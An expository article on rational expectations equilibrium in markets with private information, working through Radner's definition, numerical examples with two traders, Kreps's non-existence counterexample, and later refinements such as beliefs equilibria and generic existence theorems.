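# Rational Expectations Equilibrium with Private Information: Prices That Clear Markets Given What They Reveal

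## What is a rational expectations equilibrium?

A rational expectations equilibrium describes a market in which traders hold different private information and all know that prices reflect it. The equilibrium is a rule linking information to prices such that supply equals demand when every trader understands the rule and draws the right conclusions from the price he sees. Roy Radner, Jerry Green, David Kreps, Sanford Grossman and others developed the idea during the 1970s.

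This is a substantive restriction because a price can matter to a trader in two ways. In the textbook market, it matters only because he has to pay it. If coffee becomes more expensive, he buys less without needing to know why. But suppose he is buying shares in an oil company, and some of the other buyers have seen a drilling report. A high price still gives him a reason to buy fewer shares, but it also suggests that the report was favorable, which is a reason to buy more. Which effect is stronger depends on how he thinks the price was formed, and it was formed partly by his own orders and those of other people who reason as he does.

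Radner's own example, which the economist David Glasner quotes in *Roy Radner and the Equilibrium of Plans, Prices and Price Expectations* (2017), was an insider who bids up a security on favourable news and an alert observer who infers from the price movement that somebody has heard something. Glasner retells a real case in a later post, *Hayek, Radner and Rational-Expectations Equilibrium* (2018). Officials confiscated and destroyed a 1954 paper in which Armen Alchian, an economist at the Rand Corporation, identified chemicals used in the new hydrogen bomb by looking for companies whose share prices had risen faster than public information could explain.

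### The definition

The standard formal treatment is Radner's *Rational Expectations Equilibrium* (1979). It considers a market with *n* traders, where each trader *i* receives a private signal *sᵢ*, such as a geologist's report, before trading. The joint signal *s* = (*s₁*, …, *sₙ*) lists everybody's signals and can take only finitely many values. A trader may not see the whole list, but he knows how likely each possible list is and how it affects what the goods are worth to him.

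A price function φ assigns a market price φ(*s*) to each joint signal. Radner called it a forecast function. A trader who knows φ and sees today's price can rule out every joint signal that disagrees with his own signal, and also every joint signal that would have produced some other price. He is left with the set

{ *s′* : *s′ᵢ* = *sᵢ* and φ(*s′*) = φ(*s*) }.

His conditional expected utility from a bundle of goods is the average utility it would give him over the possibilities in this set, weighted by their probabilities. He chooses the affordable bundle with the highest average. The market clears at *s* if all the traders' chosen bundles add up to the goods that exist.

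Write *eᵢ* for the goods trader *i* starts with and *uᵢ* for his utility. Then φ is a rational expectations equilibrium (REE) if, at every joint signal *s*,

Σᵢ *xᵢ*(*s*) = Σᵢ *eᵢ*,

where *xᵢ*(*s*) maximises E[ *uᵢ*(*x*) | *sᵢ*, φ(*s*) ] subject to φ(*s*)·*x* ≤ φ(*s*)·*eᵢ*.

The price function enters the trader's problem twice, in his budget constraint and in the information he conditions on. Because of the second, one can't find the market-clearing price for each joint signal separately, as one can for each state of the world in an ordinary market. What a trader infers from φ(*s*) depends on which other joint signals would have led to the same price, so his demand at *s* depends on prices at joint signals that did not occur. With ten joint signals and one relative price, the definition gives ten equations in ten unknowns, which have to be solved together for the whole price function.

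Two other price functions are useful for comparison. Both are easier to find because they can be solved one joint signal at a time. In the unsophisticated equilibrium, each trader conditions on his own signal but not on the price φ(*s*). In the full communication equilibrium, the traders truthfully share their signals before trading, so everyone conditions on the entire list *s*.

The full communication prices also give a simple way to find an REE. Suppose no two joint signals have the same full communication price. Then anyone who knows the price function can infer the joint signal from the price. Each trader therefore demands exactly what he would have demanded after full communication, and the market clears. So the full communication prices are an REE. It is fully revealing, meaning that every trader can infer from the price all the information in the joint signal that bears on his choice.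 The argument can fail only when two joint signals share a full communication price. Radner proved, for a model of asset trading with finitely many joint signals, that this is rare in a precise sense.

### A worked example

Two traders each own 1.5 units of good *x* and 1.5 units of good *y*. There are two equally likely states. Both traders have the utility function *a*·log(*x*) + *y*, where *a* is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so good *x* is worth more to both of them in state 2. Trader 1 knows the state. Trader 2 has no information of his own. The joint signal is therefore just the state, as trader 1 sees it. (Kreps's best-known example has the same goods and the same logarithms but gives trader 2 different tastes. Balder and Yannelis (2007), in *Bayesian–Walrasian equilibria*, set out his version with these endowments.)

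Let one unit of *y* cost 1 and one unit of *x* cost *p*. A trader who knows *a* buys *x* until the utility added by the last unit, *a*/*x*, equals the utility of the *y* he gives up for it, *p*. So he demands *x* = *a*/*p*. A trader who doesn't know *a* uses its average instead, because *a* enters his utility linearly.

*Unsophisticated prices.* Trader 2 thinks the two states are equally likely whatever the price, so he always uses *a* = 1.5. Supply is 3 units. In state 1 the market clears when 1/*p* + 1.5/*p* = 3, which gives *p* = 0.833. In state 2 it clears when 2/*p* + 1.5/*p* = 3, which gives *p* = 1.167.

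Full communication prices are the prices that clear the market when both traders know *a*. In state 1, 1/*p* + 1/*p* = 3, so *p* = 0.667. In state 2, 2/*p* + 2/*p* = 3, so *p* = 1.333.

| | Price of *x*, state 1 | Price of *x*, state 2 | Trader 2 holds, state 1 | Trader 2 holds, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsophisticated | 0.833 | 1.167 | 1.80 | 1.29 |
| Full communication | 0.667 | 1.333 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

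At the unsophisticated prices, trader 2 buys 0.3 units of *x* in state 1, when it is worth little to him, and sells 0.21 units in state 2, when it is worth a lot. He is worse off in both states than if he hadn't traded, by the equivalent of 0.068 units of *y* in state 1 and 0.058 in state 2. He expects to gain when he trades, but he mistakenly treats a price of 0.833 as a bargain instead of asking why trader 1 is selling.

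### The trader who becomes sophisticated

Suppose this market opens every week with a new draw of the state, and trader 2 learns the state after each session. He will soon notice that *x* costs 0.833 in state 1 and 1.167 in state 2. He has no information of his own, but he can now infer trader 1's from the price, which makes him what Radner calls "sophisticated".

So the next time he sees 0.833, he concludes that *a* is 1 and demands 1/0.833 = 1.2 units of *x* instead of 1.8. Trader 1 also wants 1.2. Together they want 2.4 units, but there are 3, so 0.833 no longer clears the market and the price has to fall. At 1.167, each of them wants 1.71 units, for a total of 3.43, so the price has to rise. The old relation between states and prices was accurate, but it stops holding once a trader uses it to infer *a*.

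The prices 0.667 and 1.333 differ, so trader 2 can tell the states apart. He then demands 1.5 units in each state, trader 1 also demands 1.5, and the market clears. These full communication prices are therefore the REE.

These prices are also the only equilibrium. If the price differs between the two states, trader 2 learns the state from it, and the market clears only at 0.667 and 1.333. If both states had the same price *p*, trader 2 would learn nothing from it and demand 1.5/*p* in both, while trader 1 would demand 1/*p* in one and 2/*p* in the other. Total demand would then differ between the states while supply stayed the same, so *p* could not clear the market in both.

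Two features of the solution are a little odd. First, nobody trades. The traders have the same tastes and the same goods, so their only reason to trade was a difference in beliefs, which the price removes. Second, trader 2 wants 1.5 units at a price of either 0.667 or 1.333. Doubling the price does not reduce his demand because he also learns from the higher price that *x* is worth twice as much to him, and the two effects cancel exactly.

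### What the traders have to know

Balder and Yannelis object that the definition presupposes "rather omniscient agents" who know one another's tastes, endowments, beliefs and sources of information. The objection seems too strong. Trader 2 in the example needs to know that 0.667 goes with state 1 and 1.333 with state 2. He can know that without knowing what trader 1 owns or likes, or even that trader 1 exists. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, interpret the price function in this more modest way, as a statistical regularity. Traders observe many pairs of prices and returns until they learn how the two are related, and in equilibrium that relationship persists once they all act on it.

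Much of the objection remains, though. Past data show how prices and states were related while people were still learning, and in the example that was the wrong relation. Whether traders can get from that relation to the equilibrium one is a separate problem, and the definition includes no process for doing so. Glasner argues in his 2018 post that rational expectations are a property of an equilibrium, just as angles summing to 180 degrees are a property of a triangle, and that they can't bring the equilibrium about.

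Dutta and Morris (1995), in *The Revelation of Information and Self-Fulfilling Beliefs*, split the assumption into consensus, meaning that all traders have the same beliefs about how states map into prices, and what they call degeneracy, meaning that each trader is certain which price goes with each state. One can drop either part. Without degeneracy, traders might agree that state 1 could lead to any of several prices, each of which might clear the market if it came up. Dutta and Morris define a wider class of equilibria in which beliefs are self-fulfilling but need not single out one price per state.

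Timing is also a problem, because a trader has to see the price before he can learn from it, yet the price depends on what he orders. Economists usually get around this by imagining that each trader submits a complete schedule, with a quantity for every possible price, and chooses each quantity as if its price were the one that clears the market. But the definition leaves open who collects the schedules and finds the price, and whether a trader might do better by submitting a false one. To study such questions, economists describe the trading rules as a mechanism, which is a set of messages that each participant may send and a rule that turns the messages into an outcome. They then look for a Bayesian equilibrium of the mechanism, in which each player's strategy is optimal given his own information and the other players' strategies.

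### Demand with constant risk aversion

Much of the literature uses a single demand formula because the problem can then be solved by hand. The derivation here follows Grossman and Stiglitz, with the simplifying assumption that the safe asset earns no interest.

A trader can hold a risky asset that costs *P* per unit and later pays an uncertain return *u*. His utility from final wealth *W* is −exp(−*rW*), where *r* > 0 measures his aversion to risk. The measure is the same at every level of wealth, hence "constant" risk aversion. Suppose that, given his information *I*, the return is normally distributed. If he starts with wealth *W₀* and buys *X* units, then *W* = *W₀* + *X*(*u* − *P*) is normal too, and a standard property of the normal distribution gives

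E[ −exp(−*rW*) | *I* ] = −exp( −*r* [ E(*W* | *I*) − (*r*/2) Var(*W* | *I*) ] ).

To make this as large as possible he maximises the expression in square brackets, which is expected wealth less a penalty for risk:

*W₀* + *X*( E[*u* | *I*] − *P* ) − (*r*/2) *X*² Var[*u* | *I*].

Setting the derivative with respect to *X* equal to zero gives

*X* = ( E[*u* | *I*] − *P* ) / ( *r* · Var[*u* | *I*] ).

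A trader's demand is his expected return minus the price, divided by his risk aversion times the variance. If he expects a return of 10 with variance 4, the price is 9 and *r* is 0.05, he buys 1/(0.05 × 4) = 5 units. If better information halved the variance without changing the expected return, he would buy 10. Demand does not depend on initial wealth, so two traders who differ only in wealth buy the same amount. This is not very realistic, but it means that the traders' demands can be added up without tracking their wealth.

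For a trader whose only information is the price, *I* is the event that the price function took the value *P*, so *P* affects his demand both directly and through *I*. Suppose a price one dollar higher leads him to raise his estimate of the return by 40 cents, with no change in the variance. His demand then falls by as much as it would after a 60-cent rise from which he learned nothing. If he raises his estimate by the full dollar, his demand does not change, which is what happened to trader 2. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the estimate stays imperfect because of noise. The supply of the asset varies at random and uninformed traders can't observe it, so a high price may mean good news or just a small supply. Such a price function is partially revealing, meaning that it conveys some but not all of the information in the joint signal.

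### Where the concept came from

The idea that prices carry information predates the REE. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Friedrich Hayek described the price system as a way of communicating knowledge that no single mind possesses. In his example, tin becomes scarce and its users respond to the higher price by economising, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. A buyer of oil shares in an REE, by contrast, cares a great deal whether the price is high because of a drilling report or because few shares are for sale.

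Allen and Jordan (1998), in *The Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibrium*, trace the mathematical problem to a 1954 article by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani about forecasts that alter what they forecast. For instance, if a public prediction of high prices leads producers to expand, prices will turn out lower than predicted. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that a correct prediction still exists, provided the outcome responds continuously to the prediction. An REE poses a similar problem, with a whole price function in place of a single forecast, but continuity can fail. For example, Trader 2's demand in state 1 is 1.5/*p* if the two states have the same price, but 1/*p* if the prices differ by even a millionth.

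The name comes from John Muth, who introduced the term "rational expectations" in 1961 for a different problem, that of farmers who must decide how much to plant before they know the price at harvest. If they expect today's price to last, they plant too much when it is high and too little when it is low. Muth assumed instead that their expectations match what the economic model itself predicts. The unknown here is a future value, and nobody needs private information. Macroeconomists, above all Robert Lucas, adopted the assumption in this sense, which is the one most economists meet first. Radner referred readers to Robert Shiller's survey of that literature, *Rational Expectations and the Dynamic Structure of Macroeconomic Models*. In Radner's usage, traders can see the price and have to work out what other people know. He kept the term because in both cases people's behaviour helps to produce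 the relation they believe in.

The two lines of work are connected. Grossman and Stiglitz credit Lucas with the first noisy model of the kind they use, and say that Green, Grossman, and Richard Kihlstrom with Leonard Mirman applied it to the flow of information between traders.

Radner worked in general equilibrium theory, the study of all markets at once. In 1972 he defined an equilibrium of plans, prices and price expectations, in which traders share correct forecasts of the price at each future date in each possible event. Some writers date the REE from that paper, including Balder and Yannelis in their introduction, although their abstract cites Radner's 1979 paper. The later date seems right, because forecasting future prices correctly is different from inferring what other traders know from today's price. Green's and Grossman's papers of the mid-1970s introduced that inference, as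 did Kreps's *A note on "fulfilled expectations" equilibria* (1977), whose title uses another name for the REE. Kreps's note is remembered mainly for its counterexample, an economy like the one above but with trader 2's tastes reversed, so that he values *x* more in state 1 than in state 2. This economy has no rational expectations equilibrium.

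## Why can such an equilibrium fail to exist?

### Opposed tastes

Kreps's economy differs from the worked example only in trader 2's tastes. Trader 2's *a* is now 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while trader 1's is still 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Trader 2 therefore values good *x* most in the state where trader 1 values it least.

If the price of *x* differs between the states, trader 2 can infer the state from it, so both traders know their own *a*. The market then clears when 1/*p* + 2/*p* = 3 in state 1 and when 2/*p* + 1/*p* = 3 in state 2. Both equations give *p* = 1, so the price cannot differ between the states.

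Now suppose both states have the same price *p*. The market can't clear in both, for the same reason as in the worked example. Only trader 1's demand changes with the state, so total demand is 2.5/*p* in state 1 and 3.5/*p* in state 2, while supply is 3 units in both. Since the prices can neither differ nor be the same, the economy has no REE.

Suppose again that trader 2 starts out unsophisticated and then becomes sophisticated. The unsophisticated prices are still 0.833 and 1.167, because his average *a* hasn't changed. He makes the same trades at these prices as before, but this time he does quite well, because he buys *x* in state 1, when it happens to be worth a lot to him, and sells it in state 2. Compared with not trading, he gains the equivalent of 0.115 units of *y* in state 1 and 0.096 in state 2. But he could gain 0.19 in each state by inferring the state from the price, so once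 he notices the pattern he changes his orders. At 0.833 he now wants 2.4 units of *x* and trader 1 wants 1.2, for a total of 3.6, so the price has to rise. At 1.167 they want only 2.57 units in total, so the price has to fall.

In the earlier example, trader 2's inferences pushed the two prices further apart. Here they push the prices together until both equal 1, at which point he can't infer anything from the price. He then goes back to demanding 1.5 units, which separates the prices to 0.833 and 1.167 and lets him learn from the price again.

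If trader 1 told trader 2 the state, the economy would have an equilibrium in which *x* costs 1 in both states, trader 2 holds 2 units in state 1 and 1 unit in state 2, and both traders are better off than without trade. But trader 2 has to know the state to make those trades, and he can't infer it from a price that is the same in both states.

### Why the usual existence proof breaks down

Economists usually prove that an equilibrium exists with a fixed-point theorem. They define a rule that adjusts any list of prices, raising those at which demand exceeds supply and lowering those at which it falls short. If the rule is continuous, so that a small change in the starting prices makes only a small change in the adjusted ones, and if the prices stay within suitable bounds, the theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list unchanged, and the market clears at those prices.

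In Kreps's economy the list consists of two prices, *p₁* for state 1 and *p₂* for state 2. When they differ, excess demand (demand minus supply) is 3/*p₁* − 3 in state 1 and 3/*p₂* − 3 in state 2, so the rule moves both prices towards 1. When both equal *p*, excess demand is 2.5/*p* − 3 in state 1 and 3.5/*p* − 3 in state 2. At *p* = 1 these are −0.5 and +0.5, so the rule moves the prices apart again.

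The jump comes from trader 2's demand. When the price is 1 in both states, he demands 1.5 units in each. When the two prices differ even slightly, he demands about 2 units in state 1 and 1 in state 2. A tiny difference hardly affects what he can afford, but he can infer the state from it just as well as from a large one.

Prices can come arbitrarily close to clearing this market. At prices of 1 and 1.001, demand equals supply in state 1 and is 0.003 units below it in state 2. Halving the price difference roughly halves the shortfall. But this approximation requires trader 2 to double or halve his purchases in response to a price difference of a tenth of a percent, and rounding prices to the nearest hundredth would leave him with no information.

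A small change in tastes also restores an exact equilibrium. If trader 2's *a* in state 1 is 2.01 instead of 2, the full communication prices are 1.0033 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. They differ, so they are an REE. If his *a* is 1.99, the prices are 0.9967 and 1, which are also an REE. Radner's theorem that shared full communication prices are rare covers this kind of change. But lowering *a* from 2.01 to 1.99, a change of one percent, reverses the meaning of the higher price. When *a* is 2.01, the higher price means state 1, and trader 2 should buy about 2 units when he sees it. When *a* is 1.99, it means state 2, and he should buy only 1.

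Green (1977), in *The non-existence of informational equilibria*, reached a negative conclusion in the same year as Kreps. He was interested in how one trader's observation affects everyone else when they infer it from prices. Harvard's *Biography* of Green credits his 1970s work with showing that such equilibria are likely not to exist, and that those that do exist may be "unreasonably sensitive to errors in the data". The economies with 2.01 and 1.99 are a simple case of such sensitivity. The claim that equilibria are *likely* not to exist is much stronger than what Kreps's example shows, because the example depends on the two traders' values having exactly the same total in both states.

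### Zero, one or two equilibria

Radner set out the possibilities in a table of four cases. Suppose a market has two joint signals, and market-clearing prices are unique given what each trader knows. A revealing equilibrium exists if the full communication prices differ across the two signals. A non-revealing equilibrium exists if the unsophisticated prices are the same for both signals, because traders are then right to infer nothing from the price. These conditions are independent, so a market can satisfy both, either one or neither.

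| | Unsophisticated prices differ | Unsophisticated prices are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Full communication prices differ | One REE, revealing | Two REE, one revealing and one not |
| Full communication prices are the same | No REE | One REE, non-revealing |

The aligned traders from the worked example belong in the top left cell and Kreps's traders in the bottom left. The bottom right cell includes economies in which the state matters to no trader.

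The economy has two equilibria if trader 1's *a* is 1.5 in both states and trader 2's is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Trader 1 alone knows the state, but only trader 2 would use that information. If *x* costs 1 in both states, trader 2 learns nothing from the price, each trader demands 1.5 units and the market clears. The market also clears at prices of 0.833 in state 1 and 1.167 in state 2. Trader 2 then infers the state from the price and demands 1.2 units in state 1 and 1.71 in state 2, and trader 1 demands the rest.

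The revealing equilibrium satisfies the definition, but it is hard to see how it could come about. Trader 1 would submit the same demand schedule in both states, and so would trader 2, who doesn't know which state it is. The price could therefore differ between states only if whoever sets it already knows the state.

Marín and Olivier, in *Constraints and Non-Existence of Rational Expectations Equilibria*, object to equilibria of this kind. In their first example, two traders share a risk by trading an asset. Marín and Olivier then add a third trader who knows part of the asset's payoff but is forbidden to trade. By the usual definition, the economy now has an equilibrium in which the price reveals what he knows. The other two then have no reason to trade, so they lose the benefit of sharing the risk. Marín and Olivier compare this to a price set by a "malevolent" and all-knowing auctioneer.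 They propose a stricter definition, under which the price can't differ between signals that lead a trader to demand the same amount. This definition would also rule out the revealing equilibrium in the two-trader economy above.

### A failure that small changes do not cure

The stricter definition also has a drawback. Marín and Olivier describe a market in which nobody may sell an asset he doesn't own. Mr. A has private information about the asset but owns none of it. Mr. B wants more or less of it depending on his other income, which varies at random. When A's signal is bad enough, he would like to sell short but can't, so he holds nothing.

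Since A does the same thing for all bad signals, the price should reveal only that his signal is somewhere in the bad range. B then values the asset at an average over that range. But if A's signal is only slightly bad, the asset is worth more than this average, and when B has little use for the asset, the price may be low enough for A to want to buy. If he buys, his demand depends on his signal, so the price has to reveal it, and then he no longer wants to buy. As in Kreps's economy, the traders' responses contradict either assumption about what the price reveals.

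Changing the numbers does not restore an equilibrium here. Marín and Olivier find that the problem arises whenever the short-sale limit binds on an informed trader over a whole range of signals, and that adding more assets does not remove it. They liken such failures to a 1975 example by Oliver Hart, in which the range of payoffs that traders can obtain by combining assets suddenly shrinks at certain prices. In the examples here, the information in the price shrinks instead. Their result depends on the stricter definition of equilibrium. Under the usual definition, an equilibrium may still exist, but only of the kind they consider unreasonable.

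### Allowing several prices in one state

Economists have also responded by changing the equilibrium concept. In the beliefs equilibrium of Dutta and Morris, each trader assigns probabilities to the prices that might occur in each state. When he sees a price, he uses Bayes' rule to combine it with his own signal, updates the probability of each state, and chooses his goods accordingly. The beliefs are self-fulfilling if, in every state, every price the traders consider possible in that state would clear the market. Traders must agree on which prices are possible in each state but can disagree about their probabilities. If they also agree on the probabilities, Dutta and Morris call the result a common beliefs equilibrium.

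Dutta and Morris prove that a close variant of Kreps's economy has no beliefs equilibrium either, and their argument also works with the numbers used here. Suppose some price is possible in both states. When trader 2 sees that price, he demands the same amount in either state, but trader 1's demand differs between the states, so the price can't clear the market in both. Hence no price is possible in both states, and any possible price reveals the state. But once the state is revealed, the only market-clearing price is 1 in both states, which contradicts the finding that they have no possible price in common.

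The wider concept matters more where an REE does exist. Dutta and Morris construct a class of economies with a single, fully revealing REE and infinitely many common beliefs equilibria. In these economies, two traders each own one unit of *x* and one of *y*, and have utility *a*·log(*x*) + (1 − *a*)·log(*y*). Each receives a signal, H or L, and each one's *a* depends on both signals. If the two prices add to 1, a trader demands *a*/*p* units of *x*, and the clearing price of *x* is the average of the two traders' values of *a*. The numbers below satisfy their conditions, with all four joint signals equally likely.

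| Joint signal | Trader 1's *a* | Trader 2's *a* | Revealing price | Probability that the price is 0.5 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.650 | 10% |
| HL | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.475 | 20% |
| LH | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 20% |
| LL | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.350 | 10% |

If trader 1 has signal H and sees a price of 0.5, the joint signal must be HH or HL. HL is twice as likely, so he expects his *a* to be (0.70 + 2 × 0.40)/3 = 0.5. If he has signal L, he expects (2 × 0.60 + 0.30)/3, which is also 0.5. The same is true of trader 2. At this price each trader is right to ignore his own signal, because it is useful only in combination with the other's. Each demands one unit, and 0.5 clears the market whatever the joint signal. Any other probabilities in the same ratio, such as 5% and 10%, would work equally well, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

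The theory no longer predicts a definite price for each joint signal, or even how often the price will be 0.5. Somebody or something also has to vary the price at random, with probabilities that depend on a joint signal neither trader knows. Dutta and Morris relate this to "sunspot" equilibria, in which prices respond to events that affect nobody's tastes or goods, but note that sunspots with arbitrary probabilities would not work here. Their equilibria do, however, hide information without the outside noise that other models add for that purpose.

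Kreps's economy does have an equilibrium under a weaker requirement. As Dutta and Morris explain, Anderson and Sonnenschein let traders give some probability to prices that could not occur in a state. Suppose trader 2 is 90% sure that a low price means state 1 and 90% sure that a high price means state 2. He expects his *a* to be 1.9 at the low price and 1.1 at the high price, so the market clears at 0.967 in state 1 and 1.033 in state 2. These prices differ, and an equilibrium exists because trader 2 is less confident than he should be. The low price always means state 1. Some doubt about that might be reasonable after a few market sessions, but it would be odd after a thousand.

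P. McAllister proved a general existence result in 1990 for a concept close to beliefs equilibrium. Dutta and Morris suspect that this result depends on letting prices vary with facts that no trader knows, something they rule out.

### Letting the market clear only approximately

Balder and Yannelis give up exact market clearing instead. In their Bayesian–Walrasian equilibrium, a trader uses his own signal to estimate the price, averaging it over the states he considers possible, and chooses the best bundle he could afford at that estimate. He does not learn from the price itself. In place of market clearing, they require that in each state only the goods with the highest excess demand may have a positive price. When every good has a positive price, as here, excess demand must be the same for all of them, but it need not be zero.

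Such an equilibrium exists under standard conditions, chiefly that utility is continuous and concave and that traders start with some of every good. The fixed-point argument works again because a small change in prices changes their average only slightly, so it no longer matters whether two prices are exactly equal.

Balder and Yannelis compute a unique solution for Kreps's economy. Good *x* costs 0.408 in state 1 and 0.577 in state 2, with the two goods' prices adding up to 1 in each state. Trader 2 estimates the price of *x* at 0.493 and chooses 1.544 units of *x* and 1.458 of *y* in both states. Trader 1, who knows the actual prices, chooses 1.449 units of *x* in state 1 and 1.464 in state 2. Their combined demand for each good is about 0.007 units below supply in state 1 and 0.007 units above it in state 2.

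These errors are small, but the solution has other drawbacks. Trader 2's bundle costs about half a percent more than he can afford at the actual prices in state 2. He also has to commit to it before he sees the price, since a price of 0.408 or 0.577 would tell him the state. He gains almost nothing from trading, whereas under full communication he would hold 2 units of *x* in one state and 1 in the other.

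Balder and Yannelis remark that an equilibrium would still not exist in this example if traders ignored the information in prices. That is true only if trader 2 must also hold the same bundle in both states. If he may buy less when *x* costs more, the market clears exactly at the unsophisticated prices, although he would do better by learning from them. Balder and Yannelis conjecture that a repeated market could come to clear exactly as traders refine their information by observing past allocations.

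They also prefer their concept to an approximate REE because, they say, nothing seems to be known about how to compute the error in an approximate REE. In this economy, at least, that error is easy to compute. With prices of 1 and 1.001, trader 2 draws the correct inference from the price, and the imbalance is already less than half of what it is under their concept.

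## How common are equilibria that reveal everything?

Kreps's economy has no equilibrium because both states have the same full communication price. Radner proved in 1979 that such ties are negligible when there are finitely many joint signals, so nearly every economy of this kind has a fully revealing REE.

### Radner's theorem

With *L* goods, a price is a list of *L* − 1 numbers, because only relative prices matter. The full communication prices are an REE unless two joint signals, *s* and *s′*, have the same price. Radner calls such signals confounding.

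For *s* and *s′* to be confounding, the following equations must all hold:

- *L* − 1 equations for market clearing at *s* (the last market then clears automatically, because of the budget constraints)
- *L* − 1 equations for market clearing at *s′*
- *L* − 1 equations that set the two price lists equal.

That makes 3(*L* − 1) equations in only 2(*L* − 1) unknowns, the relative prices at *s* and *s′*, so there is usually no solution.

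In Kreps's economy *L* is 2, so there are three equations in two unknowns: 3/*p₁* = 3, 3/*p₂* = 3 and *p₁* = *p₂*. They have a solution because the first two happen to give the same price, 1. If trader 2's *a* in state 1 rises from 2 to 2.1, the first equation becomes 3.1/*p₁* = 3. Then *p₁* is 1.033 and *p₂* is still 1, so the third equation fails. The prices 1.033 and 1 reveal the state and are an REE.

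Counting equations and unknowns is not a proof, since Kreps's equations do have a solution. A proof must also show that a small change in the economy breaks any tie between the prices at two joint signals. Radner holds tastes and endowments fixed and varies the probabilities of the assets' payoffs given each joint signal. Changing these probabilities for *s* alone can change the prices at *s* without changing the prices at *s′*.

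He calls a set of parameters negligible if its closure has Lebesgue measure zero. Lebesgue measure is length, area or volume, extended to any number of dimensions, and the closure of a set adds all the points that the set comes arbitrarily close to. For example, a line drawn on a square is negligible. The set of fractions between 0 and 1 has measure zero but isn't negligible, because every number in that range is arbitrarily close to a fraction, so the closure is the whole interval. Using the closure makes the theorem stronger, because an economy outside it has an REE and so do all sufficiently similar economies.

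With *N* joint signals there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs that could be confounding. Each pair is confounding only on a negligible set of parameters, and the union of finitely many negligible sets is negligible. Radner needs the number of joint signals to be finite for this step. He also assumes continuous and concave utility, which ensures that full communication prices exist, and smooth demand, which makes it possible to trace how those prices change with the probabilities.

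Changes in the probabilities must also be able to change total demand, which isn't always the case. Suppose trader 1 in Kreps's economy sees only a forecast of the state, and both traders agree that a forecast of state 1 is right with probability *q*. Given that forecast, trader 1's average *a* is 2 − *q* and trader 2's is 1 + *q*, which add up to 3 whatever *q* is. The sum is also 3 given a forecast of state 2. So no change in the shared probabilities breaks the tie, although almost any change in tastes does. Whether an example is exceptional or generic therefore depends on which set of parameters is allowed to vary.

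Pietra and Siconolfi (1998), in *Fully revealing equilibria in sequential economies with asset markets*, vary the endowments instead and get a stronger conclusion. In their model, with finitely many signals and assets that pay in units of a good, *all* rational expectations equilibria are fully revealing for almost all endowments. A non-revealing equilibrium also requires the traders' total demand to be the same at different joint signals.

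The earlier economy with two equilibria shows how this works. Only Trader 1 knows the state, but his *a* is 1.5 in both states. If it is 1.51 in state 2 instead, no single price can clear the market in both states, and only the revealing equilibrium remains, with prices of 0.833 and 1.17. This equilibrium is still hard to explain, because Trader 1's demand at any given price differs by less than one percent between the states, while the equilibrium prices differ by 40 percent.

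### Differences too small to read

A difference of a millionth is enough for Radner's theorem, but only because trader 2 reads the price exactly.

Suppose he can't. Replace him with a large number of small traders who have the same tastes as he does and together own his goods. Each of them sees the price with his own random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. With these tastes a trader spends his average *a* on *x* whatever it costs, so he needs the price only to infer the state. Let *A* be the probability that these traders assign to the true state, on average. When their *a* is 2.1 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, the market clears at

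*p₁* = (2 + 1.1*A*)/3 and *p₂* = (4.1 − 1.1*A*)/3.

If *A* is 1, these are the exact equilibrium prices, 1.033 and 1. But *A* depends on how far apart the prices are relative to the errors. Solving for *A* and the prices together gives *A* = 0.912, with prices of 1.001 in state 1 and 1.032 in state 2. The higher price now means state 2, whereas in the exact equilibrium it meant state 1, because trader 1's demand pushes the price up in state 2 and the others outweigh him only if *A* is above 0.95. An equilibrium with the original order of prices exists only if the standard deviation of the errors is below about 0.0055, so an error of one percent rules it out. With smaller errors it still exists, but it no longer reveals everything.

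With the same errors, Kreps's original economy has an equilibrium. If their standard deviation is 0.01, the prices are 0.982 and 1.018, and the uninformed traders on average assign a probability of about 95% to the true state. Demand no longer jumps when two equal prices move slightly apart, because the traders can infer almost nothing from a tiny difference.

Allen and Jordan cite two 1985 papers in which Beth Allen studied whether equilibria exist when traders observe prices with noise. One covers a large economy, where the individual errors average out, as they do here. The other covers approximate equilibria. With only a few traders the errors don't average out, so a price that depends on the signals alone can clear the market only approximately. Anderson and Sonnenschein's weaker condition on beliefs also smooths demand by leaving traders in doubt. Doubt is easier to justify when it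 comes from errors in reading the price, because experience with the market doesn't remove them.

Near-ties are also much more common than exact ties. If trader 2's *a* in state 1 were drawn at random between 1.5 and 2.5, an exact tie would have probability zero, but the two prices would be within 0.01 of each other 6 percent of the time. The gaps between prices shrink quickly as the number of joint signals grows. Ten traders with two possible signals each have 1,024 joint signals. If their prices were scattered at random over a range of one dollar, the closest two would differ on average by about a millionth of a dollar. If prices were quoted in cents, most joint signals would have to share a price with others.

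### When signals vary continuously

Radner's last step fails when there are infinitely many possible signals, as when the signal is a geologist's estimate of an oil field, which can be any number in a range. Even if each pair of signals leads to the same prices in only a negligible set of economies, every economy may have some pair that does.

Whether ties occur typically depends on the dimensions of the joint signal and of prices. Let *m* be the number of independent numbers in the joint signal and *k* = *L* − 1 the number of relative prices. A pair of joint signals has 2*m* coordinates, and a tie imposes *k* equations on them, so the tied pairs typically form a set of dimension 2*m* − *k*. If 2*m* − *k* is negative, there are typically no tied pairs. The case of finitely many signals corresponds to *m* = 0.

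| Dimensions | Simplest case | Where full communication prices coincide |
|---|---|---|
| *k* > 2*m* | One signal, three relative prices: a curve in space | Typically nowhere |
| *m* < *k* ≤ 2*m* | One signal, two relative prices: a curve on a flat sheet | Where the curve crosses itself |
| *k* = *m* | One signal, one relative price: a point moving along a line | Wherever the point turns back |
| *k* < *m* | Two signals, one relative price: heights on a map | Along every contour line |

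Allen (1981), in *Generic Existence of Completely Revealing Equilibria for Economies with Uncertainty*, covers the case with many prices. She assumes that as the state varies, the traders' characteristics stay on a compact smooth manifold (a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional counterpart) whose dimension is low enough relative to the number of goods. By the count above, this means *k* > 2*m*, so one continuous signal requires at least four goods. Her result is generic in the topological sense that economies with completely revealing equilibria lie arbitrarily close to every economy that meets her assumptions, and small perturbations do not destroy the equilibria.

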